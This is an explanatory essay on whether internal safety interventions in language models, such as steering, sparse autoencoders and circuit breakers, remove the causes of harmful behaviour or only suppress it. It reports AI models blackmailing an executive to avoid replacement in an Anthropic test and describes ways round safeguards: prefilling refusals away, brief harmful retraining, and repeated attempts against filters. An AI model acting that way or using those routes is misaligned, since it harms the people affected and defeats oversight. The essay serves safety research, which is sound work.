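# Do safety methods that act inside an AI model address the causes of harmful behaviour or only its symptoms?

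## Where can a safety method act between training and output?

Developers use many methods to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from causing harm. The familiar methods work on text, for example by filtering out dangerous questions or rewarding refusals during training. Newer methods, called internal interventions, work on the computation inside the model. Researchers change the numbers the model computes while it handles a request, or change parts of the model selected for their internal role. Advocates argue that these interventions address the source of harmful behaviour, while filters and training on outputs address only its expression. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what happens between a model's training and the text a user sees.

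### From training data to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates attacks on safeguards with the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb from household items. Much of what determines the chatbot's answer happened during training, months before the user typed the request.

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the text included the chemistry of explosives, the weights end up storing some of that chemistry, though nobody chose where in the network.

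The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers may train the model to copy good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for desirable ones and a penalty for the rest. When the reward is based on people's ratings, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models learn to refuse requests for help with bombs mostly at this stage.

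The weights do not change when the request arrives. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through the layers. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular text are called its activations. The bomb request and a request for a cake recipe produce different activations, even though they pass through the same weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which has 48 layers and passes 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

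The running list of numbers has a name, the residual stream, and its structure matters for almost everything that follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step through layer $\ell$ (leaving out some rescaling) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list as it enters the layer. The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has added its output. The second part, a small network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately and does much of the fact retrieval. Both parts add to the list rather than replacing it, so whatever an early layer writes can remain available to later ones, and a researcher can intervene by adding another term to the sum.

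After the last layer, the model converts the final numbers into probabilities for the next token and outputs one token. It then repeats the process with that token included, until the answer ends or a filter stops it.

### Reading the activations

A person can't interpret a list of 5,120 numbers just by reading it. Looking at the numbers one by one rarely helps, because a single number often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so some concepts must share numbers.

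Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, and researchers can measure how strongly any given activation contains it. They usually find one by subtracting one average activation from another. To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the average activation on requests that the model should refuse and subtracted the average on requests that it should not. Adding this direction to the activations, or removing it, strongly changes how often a model refuses. Barez and colleagues warn that although such a direction can switch refusal on and off, the network may contain other, undiscovered structures with the same effect.

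A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the text is deceptive, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it.

Probes require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of features drawn from a very large dictionary,

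$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature on this particular token. Training penalises two things at once: a poor reconstruction of $h$, and strengths $z_i$ that are large or numerous. The result is that only a few features are active at a time. Many of them turn out to be interpretable, in that they respond to one recognisable topic or style of text. The reconstruction is never exact, and the unexplained remainder could contain something that matters.

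### Where each family of methods acts

Safety methods can act earliest by controlling what the model learns. Developers can filter the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they removed material related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Developers can also control which part of the network learns from chosen material. Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) restricts the updates from that material to a designated region, which developers can later switch off.

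Output supervision, the next type of method, is any training that rewards or corrects a model according to the text or actions it produces. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. These methods change the model's weights, and therefore its internals, but the training signal depends only on the output. Any internal change that produces the approved output will earn the reward.

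Feature constraints during training keep the ordinary fine-tuning data and restrict the activations. Nadaf removed a small set of directions on every pass during fine-tuning so that the training could not use them. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a similar aim. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it requires an SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features. In preventative steering, researchers push the activations along the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to limit how much of the trait the weights take on.

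Unlearning and circuit breakers work on a model that already has the unwanted ability. Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Circuit-breaker training pushes the model's representations of harmful content (the activations that such content produces) away from their original form, so that harmful generation breaks down. The two approaches overlap. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the representation of hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, and circuit breakers were presented as an extension of RMU.

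Steering happens while the model runs. In its simplest form it adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way, and a variant removes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains. Clamping is the equivalent for SAE features: the operator holds selected features at fixed values, often zero. The weights don't change in either case. If the operator stops intervening, the original model is back.

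An input filter checks the prompt and an output filter checks the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the AI company Anthropic that checks the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens as the answer appears. To save money, a probe on the main model's activations screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Although the probe looks inside the model, the system is still a filter because it leaves the activations unchanged and can only stop the text.

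One practical difference cuts across the families. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can leave out the surrounding software.

| Method family | Point on the chain | What it changes | Comes with the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of what is learned | Training data, or the updates to the weights | What the weights take in, or where | Yes |
| Output supervision | Fine-tuning | Weights, guided by the output | Yes |
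| Feature constraints during training | Fine-tuning | Activations during training, and through them the weights | Yes |
| Unlearning | After the model has learned the material | Weights | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | After the model has learned the material | Weights, guided by internal representations | Yes |
| Steering and clamping | While the model runs | Activations | No |
| Input and output filters | Before and after the model runs | Nothing in the model | No |

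A "yes" in the last column means only that the effect is present at the start, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can undo safety fine-tuning this way.

### Harm from the user and harm from the model

The bomb request is a case of misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that survive scrutiny by human overseers even though it has the information that they are wrong.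 The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where training has instilled something more like an instinctive bias.

In misuse, the harmful aim comes from the prompt, and the weights supply the knowledge and the readiness to help. In misalignment, the harmful tendency is already in the weights, and an innocent prompt is enough to bring it out. A method can therefore work well against one and be irrelevant to the other. For example, removing a model's knowledge of explosives chemistry would help against someone trying to build a bomb, but it would do nothing to stop a model from giving its overseers plausible false answers.

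### Emergent misalignment

Much of the experimental work on misalignment builds on a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. They named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

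In a control condition, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed largely none of the broad misalignment. The code was nearly identical, so it can't explain the effect alone. The implied intent behind it seems to make the difference.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored low on alignment and reasonably high on coherence, which excluded gibberish. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions were selected later because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to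 how the model behaved in general.

Researchers at OpenAI soon found the effect outside code too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice produced the effect, while correct advice in the same fields did not. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice listed robbing a bank first. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer and has no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the training draws on something already present in the model.

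Other replications make emergent misalignment look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in only one run. It also tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models it tested, which fits the pattern, since its two open models also had more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf, using a 14-billion-parameter model, could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version in the model's free answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the educational version. So a method that prevents emergent misalignment in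 a small model may be preventing something weaker than, or different from, what Betley and colleagues saw.

Emergent misalignment is useful for studying internal interventions because researchers can compare the same model before and after the fine-tuning that causes it. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the bad fine-tuning. They steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the direction of one of these, which they labelled a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

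### The claim made for circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a paper about misuse, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue for acting inside the model. They say that supervising outputs teaches a model to enter a state of refusal but leaves its harmful states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Filters, in their view, reduce exposure to attacks but remain vulnerable to clever ones. Their own method, they write, "directly controls the representations that are responsible for harmful outputs". They expect it to hold against tricks that nobody has yet thought of, because the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the trick that elicited it.

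That argument has merit and concerns more than the wording of refusals, but "responsible for" can refer to the immediate source of an output or to an earlier cause. A representation of bomb-making instructions is the immediate source of the text, but the representation comes from the weights and the prompt, and the weights come from the training data. Controlling the representation can leave knowledge of the chemistry in the weights, and that knowledge could still reach the output by another route. Zou and colleagues go further and describe the aim as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but a model that fails to produce something under attack may still have the ability. Referring to "the representations" also assumes that the training has found all of them, an assumption Barez and colleagues caution against in the case of refusal.

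Zou and colleagues did not test their technique against misalignment. They concentrated on single-turn conversations and on content that a model should never produce, and they also tested agents that received harmful requests. They suggest that the technique could also reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, perhaps just by changing the training examples. It is fairly clear which texts to collect as examples of bomb-making, but to collect examples of a model misleading its overseers, someone would first have to know which of its answers were misleading.

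## What would count as the root cause of a model's behaviour?

Deciding whether a method addresses the cause of a harmful answer requires a test for causes. The test that best fits experiments on neural networks is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, under which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

"Intervention" has a strict meaning here. Barometers fall before storms, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down, because air pressure drives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives conditions that rule out such cases. The intervention alone must set the value of X. It must not reach Y by a path that bypasses X, as happens when the mere act of taking a pill makes patients feel better. Whatever prompted the intervention must not affect Y by another path either, and Y's other causes must keep the values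 they had. The effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is then the difference

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B},$$

where $do(x)$ means that someone sets X to $x$, and $B$ stands for the background circumstances. The same change can have a large effect in one background and none in another.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this account to language models, where researchers can alter a mechanism piece by piece and see what each piece contributes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a neural network as a set of equations, one for each layer. Setting a unit to zero replaces part of one equation and leaves the rest unchanged, and each combination of input and intervention has only one possible output. Steering can have less specific effects. Strong steering may damage everything the model writes, which can reduce dangerous instructions simply because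 the model's output is incoherent. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

### One harmful answer, five causes

An emergently misaligned model may recommend robbing a bank to someone who needs money. An activation can cause such an answer, as steering with the toxic persona feature showed. A small structure in the weights can also cause it. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning behind emergent misalignment to a minimal add-on to a single weight matrix. Removing the add-on restores the original model. Training examples also count as causes, because the misalignment disappears when correct advice replaces incorrect advice in the same field. So does a reward, since broad misalignment grew when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with a grader that favoured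 inaccurate answers.

The setting in which people use the model can also be a cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text.

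These five causes do not compete. The examples or the reward shaped the weights, and the weights and the prompt together produced the activations.

Interventionists also count omissions as causes. If a plant dies because the gardener never watered it, the failure to water is a cause, since watering would have saved the plant. An omission may also explain a well-known case of misalignment. In a test by Anthropic, a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the executive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. For the Claude 4 models, that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools that a model uses when it acts on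 its own. They believe that in situations outside this training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about AI.

A model's activations can also cause blackmail. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a direction associated with desperation in the activations of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That version chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of blackmail scenarios. Adding the desperation direction to its activations raised the rate, and adding a direction for calm lowered it. According to Anthropic, these directions come from pre-training, and later training changed when they become active.

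Even if training data cause a feature to become more active, and that feature can cause a behaviour, the data may still not cause the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this problem, known as non-transitivity, as basic to research that relies on interventions. Wang and colleagues' results seem to include an example. Fine-tuning on data with only 5% malicious examples made the toxic persona feature more active, and strongly increasing that feature's activation produces misaligned answers, yet the fine-tuned model scored 0% on their misalignment evaluation. However, Dubiński and colleagues did get misaligned answers from models trained on a mix with 5% insecure code when they asked for the answer as Python text. The data in Wang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have caused misalignment too, under conditions that the standard questions did not include.

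### Comparisons from biology and medicine

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr separated proximate causes, the mechanisms at work in a living animal, from ultimate causes, the evolutionary history behind those mechanisms. By analogy, an activation is a proximate cause of a model's harmful answer and training is the ultimate cause. Mayr also warned against treating the two as rival explanations, and this warning is the part of his account that applies best to models. Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, keep the warning but would drop the word "ultimate".

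They object that the word conflates a trait's history with its function. David Haig, an evolutionary theorist, also insists that "how did it come to be so?" and "what is it for?" are different questions, as a review of his book *From Darwin to Derrida* (2020) explains. For hearts, the two questions have closely related answers, because natural selection preserved the heart for pumping blood. The analogy with AI fails here, because a model's harmful tendency may have a history but no function. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Anthropic's rewards never favoured blackmail, and later training merely failed to discourage it.

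Training is over by the time anyone uses a model, so deleting the bad examples from the training data at that point would not change how the model behaves. To act on the distant cause of its behaviour, a developer has to train a new model or change what the original training left in the weights.

Medicine's distinction between treating symptoms and modifying a disease is closer to the one at issue. Cummings (2017), in *Disease modification and Neuroprotection in neurodegenerative disorders*, defines a disease-modifying therapy as one that lastingly changes the course of a disease by interfering with the processes that kill nerve cells. Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease*, point out that no definition is universally accepted. Under the European regulator's guidance, the drug should both delay the underlying disease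 process and improve the patient's signs and symptoms.

An Alzheimer's drug may raise patients' memory scores at first without slowing their later decline. Conversely, Cummings notes that several drugs cleared plaques of the protein amyloid from patients' brains without helping the patients. A drop in the activity of a "harmful" feature in an AI model is like a cleared plaque. It shows that the safety method hit its target, but the target may not be part of what causes the harm.

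Researchers can test whether an Alzheimer's drug changes the disease or only relieves its symptoms by starting one group on the drug early and another late. If the late group catches up, the benefit was probably symptomatic. They can also withdraw the drug and see whether patients decline to the level of those who never took it. Steering fails the withdrawal test because it lasts only as long as the operator applies it. For methods that change the weights, these tests can't separate causes from symptoms. Alzheimer's progresses by itself, whereas weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a circuit breaker will last whether it removed a cause or only covered it up. Alzheimer's also has no equivalent of an attacker who searches for a way around the treatment.

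Even in medicine, treating a disease can be hard to distinguish from treating its symptoms. According to *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect*, relieving symptoms early may prevent the body from compensating in harmful ways, so a drug that treats only symptoms could have a lasting benefit. Preventative steering might work in a similar way, since it is applied only during fine-tuning but its effect on the weights could last.

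### Handles, bottlenecks and a second route

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. The 2024 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* treats a model's whole computation as a causal graph that runs from the input to the output probabilities. Anything in between can be a mediator, including a single unit, a direction or an entire layer. The indirect effect is the part of the cause's effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. The two can cancel out. For example, a representation of bomb-making might help produce the instructions and also trigger a refusal. If these influences balanced exactly, removing the representation would not visibly change the output, even though it matters on both paths.

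Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, separate two claims about the features that mediate a behaviour. A set of features is a causal handle if manipulating it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if every route to the behaviour passes through it, so the behaviour cannot return while those features are blocked. In their experiments, a causal handle was often not a complete bottleneck. Their formal definition of a complete bottleneck covers only small changes in the activations that leave the blocked features almost untouched, so other changes might still bring the behaviour back.

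Invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose that a model has two internal routes to harmful answers and that a researcher tests it on 100 prompts. Route 1 produces harm on 40 prompts and route 2 on 10. On 8 of these prompts both routes produce harm, so the number of harmful answers is

$$40 + 10 - 8 = 42.$$

Blocking route 1 leaves harm on the 10 prompts where route 2 works. Harm falls by 32 prompts out of 42, or 76%, which makes route 1 a strong handle. If further training enlarges route 2 until it produces harm on 42 prompts, the behaviour has returned by rerouting. The reduction is then zero, even though the block on route 1 still holds and a probe trained to detect route 1 would still find nothing.

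| State of the model | Harmful answers out of 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 42 | – |
| Route 1 blocked | 10 | 76% |
| Route 2 blocked | 40 | 5% |
| Both routes blocked | 0 | 100% |
| Route 1 blocked, after further training | 42 | 0% |

Route 2 seems to matter little when blocked alone, because route 1 still produces the harm on the 8 prompts they share. Blocking only route 1 also changes nothing on those prompts, so someone who tests one route at a time would conclude that neither causes the harm there. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that it makes such tests systematically miss causes.

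Geneticists meet the same problem when a backup gene takes over from a disabled one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they solve it by combining two interventions, holding the backup gene inactive while they vary the main one. The backup gene normally switches on at once, so disabling the main gene alone has no visible effect. The problem is easier to miss in the invented model, because the block looks effective until somebody trains the model again.

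### Three views of the root

On one view, an internal feature that controls a behaviour counts as its root cause. The best argument for this feature view is that training influences a model's answers only through its present weights and activations, so someone who controls the right activations doesn't need to know the history. Wang and colleagues' results support this to a degree, because different training histories led to the same feature. The toxic persona feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whichever field the bad advice came from, and the change in its activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error.

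But the fine-tuned models had not converged on that feature alone. Steering with it produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, which steering with other features could produce. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the models. In this misalignment case, then, the feature is a real cause and probably one of several. The feature view works less well for the bomb request, because the user can keep rephrasing it. Controlling a feature is enough to prevent the harmful answer only if every phrasing has to act through that feature, and steering experiments like these show only that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

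Others say the root cause is the training that built the feature. Kutasov and colleagues make the best case for this view, because they compared remedies. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The assistant declined the unethical option in every example, but misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Even so, they thought that training so close to the test would "narrowly fix the symptom". They also tried training on conversations quite unlike the tests, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader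 assessment of alignment.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate came close to zero. But Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Kutasov and colleagues have better evidence that their remedy works than that they have identified the cause. They reject faulty rewards as the source of the behaviour partly because reinforcement learning did not undo their improvements. But Anthropic ran that check on training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it reveals little about tasks meant to build other skills. The remedy also left the science fiction in the pre-training data and counteracted it with new material, including stories about well-behaved AIs. Training itself has causes, such as the decision to rely on chat data, and the interventionist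 account does not require the search for causes to stop at the training run.

The bomb request is also a problem for the view that training is the root cause. Different training data could have kept the chemistry out of the weights, but the same chemistry is useful to students and mining engineers. People call training the root cause of misuse mostly because the developer can change the training but not the user.

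That suggests that which cause counts as the root depends on the purpose and the threat. The best argument for this view starts from the $B$ in the definition of a causal effect. Someone has to choose which circumstances to hold fixed and which to vary, and the sensible choice depends on the threat. If a company keeps a model's weights secret, a user who wants bomb instructions can vary only the prompt, so a block that holds for every prompt deals with the cause that matters. If the company publishes the weights, the user can also retrain the model, and the same block may do little to stop them.

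A model can resort to blackmail without an attacker. Its working situation and the developer's later training both vary, and even the AI's name can make a difference. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a research-sabotage scenario when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI a name other than Claude. A remedy for this kind of misalignment therefore has to work in situations that nobody anticipated.

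A developer could abuse the relative view by defining the threat so narrowly that any method would count as reaching the root cause. But once the developer has specified which prompts, situations and kinds of retraining matter, whether the harmful behaviour stays absent in all of them is a question of fact. Critics can dispute the choice of threat separately. This makes the relative view the most defensible of the three. It also explains why the other two are appealing. A controlling feature is a reasonable target when only the prompt can vary, and training is a better target when the model must handle situations nobody foresaw.

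### Four criteria for removing a cause

On the relative view, a method removes the cause of a harmful behaviour if the behaviour stays absent across a stated range of changes. That range should include the main changes that could bring back a behaviour that was only suppressed.

The behaviour should also stay away in new contexts, because every causal effect depends on background conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. When they asked the model how to make money quickly, none of its answers were misaligned, but 4.3% were when they asked about making money quickly in the maritime industry. When they opened with a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. An evaluator who had never seen the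 recipes would have had little reason to mention fishing.

The behaviour should also not return under renewed training pressure, which defeated the block in the two-route example. In misuse, that pressure comes from someone who downloads the weights and retrains them on harmful material, while in misalignment it can come from the developer, whose later training may happen to reward the old behaviour. The improvements at Anthropic survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was for harmlessness, which is about the mildest pressure one could choose.

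Removal also requires that the behaviour not return through other available routes. The 8 shared prompts show why blocking routes one at a time isn't enough to establish this. Evaluators have to search for a backup while the block is in place, as geneticists do, rather than wait for later training to enlarge the backup. If there is an attacker, evaluators have to search at least as hard as the attacker does.

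The last criterion is a comparison with a model that never had the cause, and the other three need it as a standard. Almost any model will learn to give harmful answers if someone trains it hard enough, so the return of a behaviour alone doesn't prove that the cause survived. The test is whether the behaviour returns faster, or in more contexts, than it would appear in a model that never had the cause. Developers can make this comparison more exactly than doctors can with a control group of other patients, because they can copy a model and withhold the suspect material from one copy. The comparison is easy for emergent misalignment, because the model from before the bad fine-tuning still exists. For bomb chemistry, a developer would have to pre-train a second model on filtered text. Blackmail is harder still, because if the tendency comes from the way people have written about AI in general,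 it is unclear which texts to leave out of the second model's training.

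## Do filters and training on outputs leave the cause in place?

Filters are the simplest case because they leave the model unchanged. If an output filter blocks the answer to the bomb request, the model has already written some or all of that answer, and it would do so again for anyone who ran the same weights without the filter. An input filter keeps the request from reaching the model, but the model remains just as ready to answer it. A filter does change the larger system of model and surrounding software, where it can stop a harmful request from leading to a delivered answer.

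The model's output is a good place to intervene. Blocking one internal route to a behaviour may leave others open, but every route to a harmful answer ends in text, so a filter that checks everything the model writes will check the result of every route. The filter still has to recognise harmful text. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, points out that a filter model such as Llama Guard depends on its list of prohibited content and on how accurately it applies that list.

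Even a low error rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of getting through, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$), an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban use such curves only as an illustration, since real attempts are often not independent. For example, near-copies of a failed prompt may add little to the attacker's chance of success.

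A well-trained classifier can pick out instructions for a bomb, but misalignment is harder for a filter to catch because the text may contain no sign of it. For example, a false answer that satisfies expert overseers looks the same as a good one.

### What the training signal leaves open

Output supervision changes the model itself. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the approved output more likely, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It does not search for the part of the network that produced the bad output. If several internal changes would all produce the approved output, the algorithm tends towards one reachable in small steps from the current weights.

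Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes this easy to see. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

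where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. Activations appear nowhere in the formula.

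Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from before the era of chatbots. The MLP in each of its layers has 4,096 units. Each unit has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response:

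$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x).$$

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" used a probe for toxic text to find value vectors that made insults and obscenities more likely. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts selected to provoke toxic text.

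The training had suppressed the toxic behaviour but left the means of producing it in the weights. The toxic value vectors had barely changed. Tiny changes across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic units less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic units by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

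Later work, which Lee co-wrote, found this account incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They set the 256 most toxic units in each original model to their post-DPO activations and left the other units alone. If DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic units, this should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all units came to push less towards toxicity and the others came to push more, for a net reduction. Part of that reduction came from units that push away from toxicity and had become more active.

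The correction shows that DPO worked through far more than a few toxic units, and that it is too simple to say the model learns to avoid an intact toxic region. But it doesn't show that DPO removed the ability to write toxic text, because both studies found that the weights hardly changed. Yang and colleagues also matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in toxicity by editing activations while the model ran, although the edited models did somewhat worse on a test of overlap with real text. In this case, training on outputs had much the same effect as steering activations.

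### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal training can reduce harmful answers largely by changing their first few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023, opened its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such an opening on the version of the model without safety training. When they started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pre-training that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

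Safety training therefore only has to make a few opening words more likely. To test whether it does more, Qi and colleagues compared how models with and without safety training predicted each token of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer can thus avoid most of the effect of safety training. As the models were given more of a harmful answer, the rate at which safety-trained models continued it rose from near zero to over 50%. An attacker can also retrain the model. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

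Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers for training don't write half a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at the start almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one. The researchers therefore added examples that begin as harmful answers and turn into refusals, which is still a form of training on outputs. The resulting models often held up better against common attacks.

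Other researchers have found small internal structures that control refusal, including the direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. These findings show that some refusal behaviour is separable in the models tested, but they provide little evidence about other models or about the rest of what makes a model safe. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against concluding that a model's safety as a whole is a filter added on top of a dangerous system.

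*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when models acting as agents received safety training and then training for helpfulness alone, they kept much of the gain in safety. This fits poorly with the idea that safety training works like an added filter. It doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' result, because training for helpfulness works against safety less strongly than training on harmful answers does. Safety training can therefore be easy to undo on purpose and still survive a developer's ordinary further training.

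### Right answers by a worse route

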